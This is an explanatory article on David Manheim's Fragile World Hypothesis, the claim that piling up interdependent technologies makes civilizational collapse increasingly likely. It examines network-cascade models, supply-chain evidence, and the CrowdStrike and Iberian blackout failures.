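# David Manheim's Fragile World Hypothesis

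## What the Fragile World Hypothesis claims

The Fragile World Hypothesis is the claim that if people keep developing technology indefinitely, civilization will come to depend on so many interlocking systems that some shock will almost certainly bring all of it down. The danger comes from needing many useful technologies at once, such as satellites, supply-chain software and chip factories, after the older ways of managing without them have gone. None of the technologies has to be dangerous in itself.

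David Manheim proposed the hypothesis in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), an eight-page paper in the journal *Futures*. Manheim completed a PhD in public policy and decision theory at the RAND Corporation, according to the Foresight Institute. By his own account, he founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience and leads its research and policy work. He wrote the paper as an addendum to a hypothesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it is hard to understand without knowing that hypothesis.

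### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Humanity has pulled out many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

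Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. But that only became clear after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If the physics had turned out otherwise, Bostrom argues, no amount of secrecy would have kept the recipe from spreading, and many cities would have burned.

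Informally, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Nick Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features. First, states lack the surveillance and interception needed to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely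 out of self-interest, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people govern the world. He names a separate, more demanding version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He does not try to prove either version. He considers it an open question whether the main hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

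Bostrom sorts the ways a world can be vulnerable into four types:

- Type-1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people with apocalyptic motives are enough to bring it about, as with the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them, as in a Cold War where either side could find the other's submarines and whoever struck first would come through nearly unscathed.
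- Type-2b: a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging and the damage adds up, as it would if greenhouse gases were heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated and mean no harm set off the disaster by accident, for example with a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

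### A fifth possibility

In each of these cases, a specific thing does the damage: a bomb, a first strike, a gas, or an experiment. Manheim suggests a fifth case, in which "the simple accumulation" of white and gray balls, rather than any one of them, leads to fragility and, unless strong forces counteract it, to collapse.

Manheim's argument relies on a difference between Bostrom's informal and precise formulations of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Manheim thinks a proof that the urn contains no black ball is implausible, but he grants it for the sake of argument. Such a proof would refute the informal version but not the precise one, which concerns a set of capabilities, because a set can be deadly even if none of its members is. This seems right on Bostrom's own wording. It is also why Manheim presents a fragile world as one kind of vulnerable world and does not dispute the other four.

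The new case is close to Type-2b. Manheim compares the resilience of the whole system to a stable climate, since both are public goods, and firms pay for too little resilience. The difference is that in a fragile world, useful things and everyone's dependence on them accumulate, rather than a harmful by-product like carbon dioxide.

Manheim replaces the urn with the explore/exploit tradeoff from machine learning, because the balls already drawn from an urn don't affect the next draw. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A cautious gambler tries a few, finds one that pays 2 to 1 slightly more than half the time, and stays there. A bolder one keeps looking for a machine that pays 50 to 1 a quarter of the time. The bold gambler does far better if that machine exists, but otherwise has wasted coins on the search. The best strategy is notoriously hard to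 work out. Manheim repeats a story that Allied analysts in the Second World War suggested giving the problem to the Axis to waste its time too.

A gambler choosing among slot machines risks only a poor return, so Manheim replaces the gambler with a robot exploring a landscape. The robot represents human civilization, and the rewards scattered across the landscape represent new technologies. The robot can return to places where it has found rewards or try a new direction, but some directions hide traps that would destroy it. These traps represent Bostrom's black balls. The robot must explore to reach the great rewards, but if it is too bold, it eventually walks into a trap. In this model, Bostrom's proposal to steer research away from the most dangerous technologies amounts to fencing off parts of the landscape.

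The fifth possibility is that the robot changes the ground it moves over. It may dig too deep, or disturb the slopes until its next movement starts an avalanche or brings down the mine. A step that would have been safe early on can be fatal later solely because of the steps before it, so nobody could find the danger by examining inventions one at a time. The analogy makes the idea intelligible, but whether technology behaves this way depends on how people build and connect actual systems.

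### The wording in 2018 and 2020

In his 2020 paper, Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, "systemic fragility will increase to the point that the possibility of a shock" big enough to cause complete collapse "approaches certainty."

Manheim's December 2018 preprint, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, already contained the fifth possibility and the comparison with exploring a landscape, though without the robot. He wrote that collapse might come once the total footprint of the exploration grew large enough. The hypothesis itself was more specific. It held that fragility would rise until "ever-smaller shocks," of a size that can cause partial failures, became "increasingly likely to cause complete collapse," and that the probability of such shocks would approach certainty.

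The older sentence includes a mechanism that the 2020 sentence doesn't specify. In the older version, the largest shock civilization can survive keeps shrinking, and because small shocks are common, one eventually exceeds that limit. The 2020 sentence also allows for failures becoming larger or more likely to happen together, both of which Manheim discusses later in the paper.

The looser wording is a problem because almost any risk approaches certainty over an indefinite period. If a shock sufficient for collapse has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is about 63 percent within a thousand years and over 99 percent within five thousand, even though fragility has not increased. The distinctive claim of Manheim's hypothesis must be that technology increases the yearly chance itself. This is clear in the 2018 sentence, but the 2020 sentence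 has to be read charitably to mean the same thing. Neither sentence includes a date or a rate.

### Two farms

Manheim uses "fragility" to mean the tendency of a system to stop working when a part of it fails or a shock occurs. He never formally defines the term, but illustrates it with an example of two farms.

The most efficient farm of an earlier age needed a family to run it, draft animals, and a blacksmith to make the plows and shoe the horses. Losing any one of these would eventually have stopped the farm. Such farms were still fairly stable because they needed few things, many of which had substitutes, and because one farm's bad luck was usually unrelated to its neighbor's, so a farmer in trouble could borrow from a neighbor.

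A modern farm needs GPS satellites, specialized chips for its machinery, the fabrication plants that make those chips, and an internet connection to remote servers that run machine-learning software on its data. It also needs skilled workers, finance and knowledge of regulations. If the servers go down, a corn farm may not know which areas need more or less water, or may be unable to run its computer-controlled irrigation at all. A dairy farm may lose access to its records of supplies and usual orders, which it would have kept on paper decades ago, and end up unable to feed its cows.

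By this account, the old farm was fragile too, since losing the blacksmith was enough to make it fail. But it failed alone, while the farms around it kept working. How much the modern farm differs in this respect seems to depend on which dependencies are counted. The 2018 preprint includes an iron mine among the old farm's needs, which many farms might have shared, while the 2020 version replaces the mine with the family. Still, a farmer with a sound plow would have months or years to adjust to a mine closing, whereas a software failure can leave cows unfed the same week.

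The modern farms share a danger that Manheim calls systemic risk, in which the failure of a single component has knock-on effects throughout a system. Definitions vary slightly. According to Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues' *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), early definitions stressed the failure of a whole system rather than some of its parts, while later ones stress how small disruptions grow as they spread. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Briefing note on systemic risk* associates the term with impacts that cross from one sector to another as people, goods, capital and information move.

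How fast a failure spreads depends on what engineers and sociologists call coupling. According to Charles Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the steps in a tightly coupled system can't be delayed or reordered, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a part that fails, so other parts fail too. A university is loosely coupled because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. The dairy farmer's paper records were a form of slack. Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate properties, since a dam is tightly coupled but quite simple, whereas Manheim holds that technological systems tend to become tightly coupled as people make them more efficient and complex.

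The opposite of fragility is resilience, a term Manheim traces to ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, contrasted the engineer's interest in constant performance with the question of whether a system persists through repeated unexpected events. One of his examples is a small crater lake in Italy, which stayed unproductive and stable for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, in about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which seems to have slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake rapidly became a different kind of lake. Resilience in this sense is the capacity to absorb change up to a limit, and a long period of stability doesn't show that the limit is far away. The official definition in UNDRR's *Resilience* (2017) is broader and includes timely adaptation and recovery as well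 as withstanding the shock.

### Growing, inevitable, existential

Manheim makes three claims about fragility, with different degrees of confidence. He is most confident about the trend, concluding that technological complexity creates a "significant and growing risk of global catastrophe." He is more cautious about the present, writing that the risk from the modern farm's dependence is "likely not yet critical."

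Manheim presents the inevitability of this growing risk only as a hypothesis. It rests on several assumptions, including that new technology will keep favoring efficiency over robustness and that weak points will stay hard to find, and he accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. A reader can therefore accept that the risk is growing without accepting that its growth is inevitable. Contributors to *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describe a weaker version along these lines, in which collapse may never come but deserves as much concern as extinction.

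The claim that the result could be existential has the least support. In the abstract, Manheim calls fragility a source of "catastrophic or even existential risk," and in the introduction he writes that systemic failures might lead to inevitable extinction. But the preconditions he sets out in 2020 are for collapse, which is a different event from extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues take the death of at least a tenth of humanity as a rough marker of global catastrophe, and treat collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe as separate possibilities within that range.

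Manheim addressed this gap in the preprint. He wrote that even if food supplies collapsed almost completely, it seemed implausible that no self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity would survive. But he argued that the collapse would probably be gradual enough to cause shortages, that such groups would be less likely to escape notice in a closely connected world, and that others would take huge risks to capture supplies, which could cause further collapse. He gave no historical case or model to support this argument, and the 2020 paper omits it without replacing it.

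EA Forum contributors describe another way humanity could permanently lose its potential, even if people survived. Rebuilding after even one collapse might be very difficult, each further collapse might make the next recovery harder, and a rebuilt society might have much worse values than the present one.

Manheim's introduction also makes his case look weaker on this point than it is. He describes Bostrom's hypothesis as one about a technology that leads to extinction by default, but Bostrom's threshold is far lower. A fragile world would count as a vulnerable world if its collapse killed 15 percent of humanity, or cut world output by more than half for over a decade, even if everyone else lived to rebuild.

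## The theoretical case that technology makes systems fragile

### Systems that need every part

The simplest reason to expect complex technology to be fragile is arithmetic. Suppose a system needs all N of its parts, and each part i has a chance F_i of failing, independently of the others. The system keeps working only if every part does, so Manheim puts its chance of failure at

1 − ∏(1 − F_i),

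where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all N parts. Manheim gives no worked examples, but the formula is easy to illustrate. If every part has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, a system with 10 parts has about a 9.6 percent chance of failing, and a system with 100 parts has about a 63 percent chance. As Manheim points out, the total grows more slowly than the sum of the individual chances but is far higher than their average.

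A system's fragility also depends on how reliable its parts are and whether they have backups. If each of the 100 parts had only a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing would be 9.5 percent, about the same as the 10-part system's. If engineers instead kept the original parts and gave each an independent backup with the same 1 percent failure rate, a part and its backup would both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the system's chance of failing would drop from 63 percent to about 1 percent.

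This only works if the backups are independent. Suppose a tenth of all failures come from something that disables both copies, such as a flood or a design flaw. The system's chance of failure rises again to about 10 percent, roughly what it would be with ten times as many parts and independent backups. A third copy would barely help, since the shared cause would disable it too. Once a system has backups, shared causes of failure can matter more than the number of parts.

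The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this way of dividing up failures the beta factor model. It mostly uses more detailed models that also cover failures of some but not all copies. Buying different equipment doesn't always solve the problem. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people working separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But several programs failed on the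 same case substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed at once. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Shared causes of failure can make a single system more reliable. Suppose a system has no backups and needs all 100 of its parts, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. The system fails 63 percent of the time if the parts fail independently, but only 1 percent of the time if they always fail together. Shared causes do harm when they disable a system's backups too, or when they make many systems fail at the same time. Simultaneous failure is the difference between Manheim's two farms, because a farmer can't borrow from a neighbor whose software has stopped working for the same reason.

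### Networks that depend on each other

Real dependencies often run in both directions. Power stations, for example, rely on communications networks for control, and those networks need electricity. Manheim accepts that his formula is too simple for such cases, but says more complex analyses show the same trend. He cites a model that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010.

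The model has two randomly connected networks with the same number of nodes. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The modelers remove some nodes from one network at random. The partners of those nodes fail, which cuts other nodes off from the largest cluster in the second network, and the partners of those nodes then fail in the first. Because the two networks have different connections, each round can cut off nodes that the previous round left working.

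A single random network of this kind falls apart when its surviving nodes average fewer than one link each. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46 links. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network therefore keeps a large connected cluster until it loses about 75 percent of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 percent.

The pair also collapses more abruptly. In a single network, the largest cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as more nodes fail. In the pair with four links per node, about 31 percent of nodes still work at the threshold, but slightly more initial damage leaves almost none. If the initial damage is less than the threshold amount, each round of failures is smaller than the last and the cascade eventually stops. Beyond that amount, no surviving cluster of any size can sustain itself.

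A single network with a few highly connected hubs usually withstands random failures well. In the interdependent model, however, such networks are more vulnerable than ones with evenly spread connections, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

These results depend on every node needing a partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let some nodes work independently in *Interdependent networks*. They found that weaker coupling turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline, although failures still pass back and forth. In random networks with an average of four links per node, the change from sudden to gradual happens when half the nodes are dependent.

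In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) found no such safe level for grid-shaped networks, which they use to represent infrastructure with mostly short links. Any nonzero fraction of dependent nodes led to an abrupt collapse. A single grid falls apart after losing about 41 percent of its nodes, and two fully dependent grids after losing about 17 percent. However, their model lets a node's partner be anywhere in the other network, whereas a real power station may well depend on equipment nearby.

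Connections can help contain failures as well as spread them, but all of these models include only the spreading. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated networks in which each node passes load to its neighbors when it reaches capacity. Adding some links between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in either one by about 70 percent, since the other network could absorb excess load. This chance was lowest when about 7.5 percent of nodes had a link to the other network, and it rose again with more links. The new links also made the largest cascades across both networks combined somewhat larger, mainly by increasing the total load the system could carry.

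In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues modeled the Polish power grid together with a communications network. A control center used the communications network to detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the overload spread. In two of the model's three versions, more coupling made the grid more robust, and connecting every node was best. Coupling did harm only in the third, where losing communications at a site immediately shut down its generators and electricity use, an assumption Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. When they instead used a simple model like Buldyrev's, having no coupling was best.

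Manheim's claim that more complex analyses show the same trend is therefore too strong. The models support only the conclusion that interdependence is dangerous when failures spread easily between systems and the connections do little to contain them. Whether technology makes these conditions more common depends on what people build.

### Why fragility might keep growing

Manheim assumes that new technology will keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. He acknowledges that fault-tolerant distributed computing arguably improves both, and that modern computer networks are robust because people designed them to be. But he argues that designers prepare for the faults they expect and then economize on those preparations, for example by keeping as few backups as possible. This leaves the system exposed to unexpected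 faults.

This may be right, but if good design can make a complex network robust, complexity alone doesn't make fragility inevitable. The argument then has to rest on people's incentives and on what they fail to foresee.

Manheim contrasts engineered backups with the ecological resilience that Holling described. In an ecosystem, many species can fill a similar role, often at different scales. Engineers usually rely on one system and a nearly identical backup. Programmers replace pieces of code that do the same job with one shared piece, which makes software easier to maintain but means that a flaw in the shared piece affects everything that uses it. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that even separately written versions of a program are less diverse than one might hope.

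Manheim argues that global markets are consolidating, so competition between firms may not supply the missing diversity the way evolution does. He adds that in 2007 large, complex banks created systemic risk instead of spreading it out.

He also assumes that growth won't produce so much abundance that societies can easily spare the resources for robustness. His example of such abundance is Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia," a future in which resources grow much faster than demand. For contrast, he cites Robin Hanson's scenario of simulated human minds, in which intense competition uses up any surplus.

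However, society may become safer without anything as extreme as Paretotopia. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that safety is a luxury. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk of existential catastrophe could then rise for a while and later fall. This argument seriously challenges Manheim's assumption, but it relies on a planner choosing policy for everyone, and Manheim worries partly that nobody does this.

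The assumption Manheim considers most critical is that fragility will stay hard to identify. If people could predict failures reliably, they could add backups where needed instead of paying for general resilience. In his 2018 preprint, Manheim suggested that computer simulation might eventually make such predictions possible.

In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, Crutchfield (2020) suggests that fragility may stay hidden because parts that people understand separately can interact to produce new patterns of behavior, which designers can't usually predict from the parts. But Crutchfield says that systems fluctuate more as they approach a change from one stable pattern to another, which might provide a warning. Bashan and colleagues are less optimistic about warning signs before sudden network collapses, since most nodes may be working well just beforehand.

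### From failures to collapse

A fragile system can fail often without bringing down civilization. Manheim says collapse happens only if people can't replace failed systems with simpler ones, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and failures spread between systems or strike many at once.

Simpler replacements may be unavailable because of path dependence, meaning that earlier choices limit later options. Farms throw out old equipment, and skills disappear when older workers leave. An old program may only run inside an emulator on a new computer, and the old hardware is hard to make because the production lines are gone. A flaw may also go unnoticed through many versions of a system. By the time it causes a failure, Manheim suggests, the last safe version may be four or five versions back.

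In 2018 Manheim described a hypothetical network that nobody could restart. Its transmission system needs its routing system, but people can only set up the routing system by using the transmission system. The original engineers avoided the problem by using an earlier version, so someone would have to mail copies of that version to every site. This would work only if the mail and telephones didn't also need the network.

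This kind of path dependence makes recovery slower and harder, though not necessarily impossible. People might build a new simple system instead of recreating an old one. In either case, they would have to do it before they run out of food, electricity or other essentials.

The argument requires failures to be rare, because frequent failures would alert people to the danger and prompt repairs. This seems to conflict with the formula, which implies that systems with many parts fail often. Manheim argues that firms spend enough on reliability to prevent most small failures but not enough to remove the underlying risk. With fewer failures to learn from, people keep adding complexity, and the remaining failures affect larger and more closely connected systems. In the preprint he calls this a "complexity overhang."

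Brummitt and colleagues similarly found in simulations that isolating a network reduced its smallest cascades but made its largest ones more likely. They compare this to putting out small forest fires, which lets vegetation build up and fuel larger fires.

The difficulty with this argument is that a robust system would also fail rarely, so a long record without serious failures could mean either that engineers have solved the problem or that danger is accumulating. To tell the difference, someone would have to examine how the system responds to stress, not just count its failures.

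Manheim accepts that several independent failures are extremely unlikely to coincide. His hypothesis therefore holds only if failures become more correlated or individual failures become larger. He expects greater correlation because firms save money by outsourcing to the same specialized suppliers, so one supplier's failure can affect a whole economy.

Firms are unlikely to prevent this on their own because resilience is a public good. A firm that fails completely loses only its own business, even if its failure costs others much more. Firms therefore spend less on preventing failure than would be best for society.

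In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) show how this could happen in a mathematical model. Each firm needs several specialized inputs and can pay to make its relationships with suppliers more reliable. For a range of conditions, firms acting in their own interest leave the network on what Elliott and colleagues call a precipice. Production can withstand isolated problems such as a factory fire, but output falls sharply if all supply relationships become even slightly less reliable, perhaps because credit is harder to get. A planner maximizing welfare would never choose this position.

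The model supports Manheim's public-good argument better than it supports his claim about the long-run trend. The precipice appears only when production is complex, which fits his account, but networks invest enough to stay away from it if they are productive enough relative to the cost of maintaining supply relationships. Technology could therefore move an economy toward the precipice by making products more complex, or away from it by making production more profitable.

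### Does the risk actually rise?

Judging which effect is stronger requires a measure of fragility, and Manheim never defines one. Fragility could mean the chance that a system fails, the smallest shock that would destroy it, or the size of its worst failure. One of these can improve while another worsens. In Brummitt and colleagues' simulations, adding a few links between two networks made each network safer from large cascades but made the worst cascades across both larger.

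Crutchfield proposes measuring how much information a system stores about its past, how it organizes that information, and how it uses it to produce future behavior. This would measure structure rather than fragility, and Crutchfield acknowledges that a highly structured system is fragile only under certain conditions. Based on the network models, a more direct measure would be the share of nodes that must fail before the rest collapse. Manheim doesn't estimate this share for any real system or show that it has fallen over time.

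The trend matters because even a constant yearly risk makes collapse almost certain eventually. The figures below are illustrative and are not Manheim's. They show how much the outcome depends on how the risk changes, starting in each case from a 0.1 percent yearly chance of collapse.

| How the yearly chance changes | Chance of collapse within 300 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
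| Stays constant | 26% | 63% | Certain |
| Halves each century | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls to a half in the second century, a third in the third, and so on | 17% | 25% | Certain |
| Doubles each century | 50% | Over 99% | Certain |

Halving the risk every century leaves about an 82 percent chance that collapse never happens. In the third case the risk also keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual collapse. Even so, the cumulative chance of collapse would take more than a million years to reach 63 percent. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-term survival is possible only if the total risk, added up over all future time, is finite.

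Manheim therefore needs to show that the yearly risk rises, or at least doesn't fall fast enough. He gives reasons to expect efficiency, hidden flaws and underinvestment to push the risk up, but he doesn't show that their effect outweighs that of better design, greater wealth and better prediction.

Stopping technological development forever would also make collapse almost certain if present technology already carries some constant yearly risk of it. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero, because growth can bring both safer technology and more willingness to pay for safety.

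## What actual failures show about cascades and collapse

### Manheim's examples

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan closed the Onahama factory, the world's only source of Xirallic, a pigment for black and red car paints. Carmakers had already tried to protect themselves against component shortages, but Manheim says they then discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from Onahama. Li and Anupindi's *Are you Resilient?* reports that shortages of the pigment and of Renesas computer chips caused month-long delays in car production.

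The paint suppliers were like backups with a common cause of failure, because a single flood could stop all of them. The harm was limited, though, since a carmaker that runs out of one pigment can still paint its cars another color. Manheim took the example from Sheffi and Lynn's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014). They thought recent disruptions might be "harbingers of things to come," but they also argued that the global economy had not yet experienced a systemic supply-chain disruption.

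Manheim says that dependencies like this are typical. He says a 2015 working paper by Wang, Li and Anupindi found that 12 to 13 percent of the direct suppliers to firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing depended on the same second-tier suppliers (the suppliers' own suppliers). However, in Li and Anupindi's summary of the paper, the 4,538 firms were either in the high-tech sector or supplied it. On average, 20 percent of a firm's second-tier suppliers served at least two of its direct suppliers, and 2.3 percent served at least five. The summary doesn't include Manheim's figure, and its percentages can't confirm it because they are shares of second-tier suppliers, not direct ones.

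The study does support his broader point that firms can share a supplier without knowing it. Twenty of Dell's direct suppliers and 21 of Sony's bought from STATS ChipPAC, a semiconductor company that sold nothing directly to any hardware manufacturer in the S&P 500. *When Ignorance Is Not Bliss*, the later journal version, also found that bad news at second-tier suppliers lowered the stock returns of the firms at the end of the chain, especially when the suppliers were heavily shared. But stock returns reflect investors' expectations and don't measure how much production stops. The study also doesn't show that firms share more suppliers than they used to.

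Manheim's other examples come from computing. When the customer-management service Salesforce went offline in 2019, sales work stopped briefly in many industries. Spectre, a security flaw disclosed in 2018, affected processors from competing manufacturers because they all used the same method of guessing which instructions would come next. Manheim uses it to argue that an industry can share a weakness even without a monopoly. But Spectre lets attackers read secret data without stopping the processors from working, so it is an example of a shared flaw rather than a cascade.

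### How the 2011 earthquake's losses spread

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured how far the effects of the same disaster spread through Japan's economy. They had data on about half of Japan's firms, including who bought from whom. They compared firms' sales growth in the following year by how many supply links separated them from the disaster area, using more distant firms as a control group.

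Growth fell by 3.8 percentage points among customers of the firms that were hit, and by 2.8 points among those customers' own customers. It fell by 3.1 points among suppliers of the firms that were hit, and by 2.1 points among those suppliers' own suppliers. The effects were smaller still for firms further removed in the supply chain.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, and their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. By simple arithmetic, national growth would have fallen by about 0.1 points if the damage had stayed there. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points. Without supply links between firms inside and outside the area, the model gave a loss of 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage.

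A loss of 0.47 percentage points was large for a country whose economy had grown by an average of 0.6 percent a year over the previous decade. But it was a slowdown, and the losses shrank as they moved along the supply chain. The network models produce this pattern when the initial damage is below the threshold for collapse. The measurements don't show how far away that threshold was.

The result also depends on where the shock happens. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that an earthquake in the Tokai region, a manufacturing hub in central Japan, could cut growth by up to 2.17 percentage points, with a probability of more than 10 percent over 30 years.

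Supply chains may not be the only reason the losses lasted. Carvalho and colleagues present their explanation as complementary to that of Schnell and Weinstein (2012), who blamed the long fall in industrial production on a persistent drop in energy output after the disaster.

How far a disruption spreads also depends on whether buyers can find substitutes. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) argues that losing a supplier disrupts a supply chain only if the buyer can't replace it, and that suppliers of specialized inputs are harder to replace. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) calls the 2011 earthquake the strongest empirical evidence for this mechanism. It also describes a study of US opioid distribution in which sending substitutes through existing supply links reduced and delayed shortages.

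Counting a farm's or a factory's dependencies therefore isn't enough to measure its fragility. Manheim's argument is strongest where new technology makes inputs more specialized, and weaker where it gives buyers more alternatives.

### Later failures

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update used 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, Windows crashed.

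CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of the Windows computers running its software were online again by July 29.

The computers failed together because they all received the same file, not because they infected or overloaded one another. This makes it a common-cause failure. The damage then spread to services that relied on the computers. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

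The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was a true cascade. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators, reconstructed it in a factual report that October. As voltage on the Spanish grid rose, generators disconnected, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. The grid collapsed completely within 30 seconds of its first large loss of generation, too fast for operators to intervene.

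Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and a small part of France lost it briefly. The rest of Europe kept its electricity because the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16.

Manheim describes a hypothetical network that nobody could restart. A power grid could have the same problem after a blackout, because many power stations need electricity to start. But operators had prepared for this by keeping some plants that can start without outside power. Spain's connections to France and Morocco also helped end the blackout by supplying electricity. The operators' preparation fits Manheim's view that engineers can prepare for the failures they expect, but it doesn't show how they would cope with an unexpected one.

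| Event | Trigger | How it spread | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment shortage, 2011 | Disaster closed the only factory | Common cause | Carmakers using the pigment | Month-long production delays |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty software update | Common cause, then knock-on disruption | 8.5 million computers | About 99 percent online after ten days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Rising voltage and generator disconnections | Cascade | Mainland Spain and Portugal | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

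People made up for failed technology in both the CrowdStrike and Iberian cases. Manheim acknowledges that organizations are often more robust than their machines, and that this makes the combined system less fragile. But he worries that automation is removing people from the process. If fewer people know how to repair a computer or restart a grid, the same technical failure could last much longer.

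### Why past recoveries settle little

Modern civilization recovered in all of these cases, which is good evidence against a very high yearly risk of collapse but not against a small one. Suppose civilization has depended on digital networks for 50 years, with a constant yearly chance of collapse. If that chance were 6 percent, the probability of getting through all 50 years would be almost 5 percent. If it were 0.1 percent, the probability would be about 95 percent, so a record without collapses would be almost as likely as if there were no risk at all. The record is even weaker evidence about future risk if the risk is rising, because the earlier years were safer than the later ones will be.

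The cases don't show that risk is rising either. People remember these failures because they were unusual, and reports rarely cover a factory that kept running because it had a spare supplier. ENTSO-E's panel called the Iberian blackout the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years, which could mean that the danger is growing or that such blackouts are rare.

To find a trend, researchers would need to count failures over several decades using the same definition. They would also need to record how many people each failure affected, how long recovery took and how many systems could have failed. Counting outages alone could be misleading, because if Manheim is right about the complexity overhang, their number could fall as the danger grew.

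### AI and hidden flaws

Manheim's most critical assumption is that fragility will stay hard to identify. AI has weakened the case for this assumption, at least for software flaws. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into phones and web browsers worldwide. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google's Big Sleep team, 2024) reports that SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it appeared in an official release.

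SQLite is the sort of shared component that worries Manheim, and AI helped people find a flaw in it before the flaw could cause a widespread failure. If AI finds flaws sooner, fewer versions will also separate a flawed system from the last safe one.

But defenders who find a flaw have to fix it before attackers exploit it, and attackers can use AI to search for the same flaw. Fixing it in time is harder once the flawed version is in wide use, because every computer running it needs the fix.

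Hurried fixes can cause failures too. The CrowdStrike failure shows what can go wrong when a company sends a faulty change to millions of computers at once, though that update had nothing to do with AI-discovered flaws.

Finding a dangerous dependency between organizations also requires different information from finding a flaw in a program. An AI model can read SQLite's public source code, but it can't find out that several paint companies use the same pigment factory unless someone gives it their purchasing records. Li and Anupindi cite a survey of 537 firms in which 31 percent did not know where their supply disruptions originated. Better AI could help map these dependencies, but firms would first have to collect and share the data.

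### From large failures to collapse

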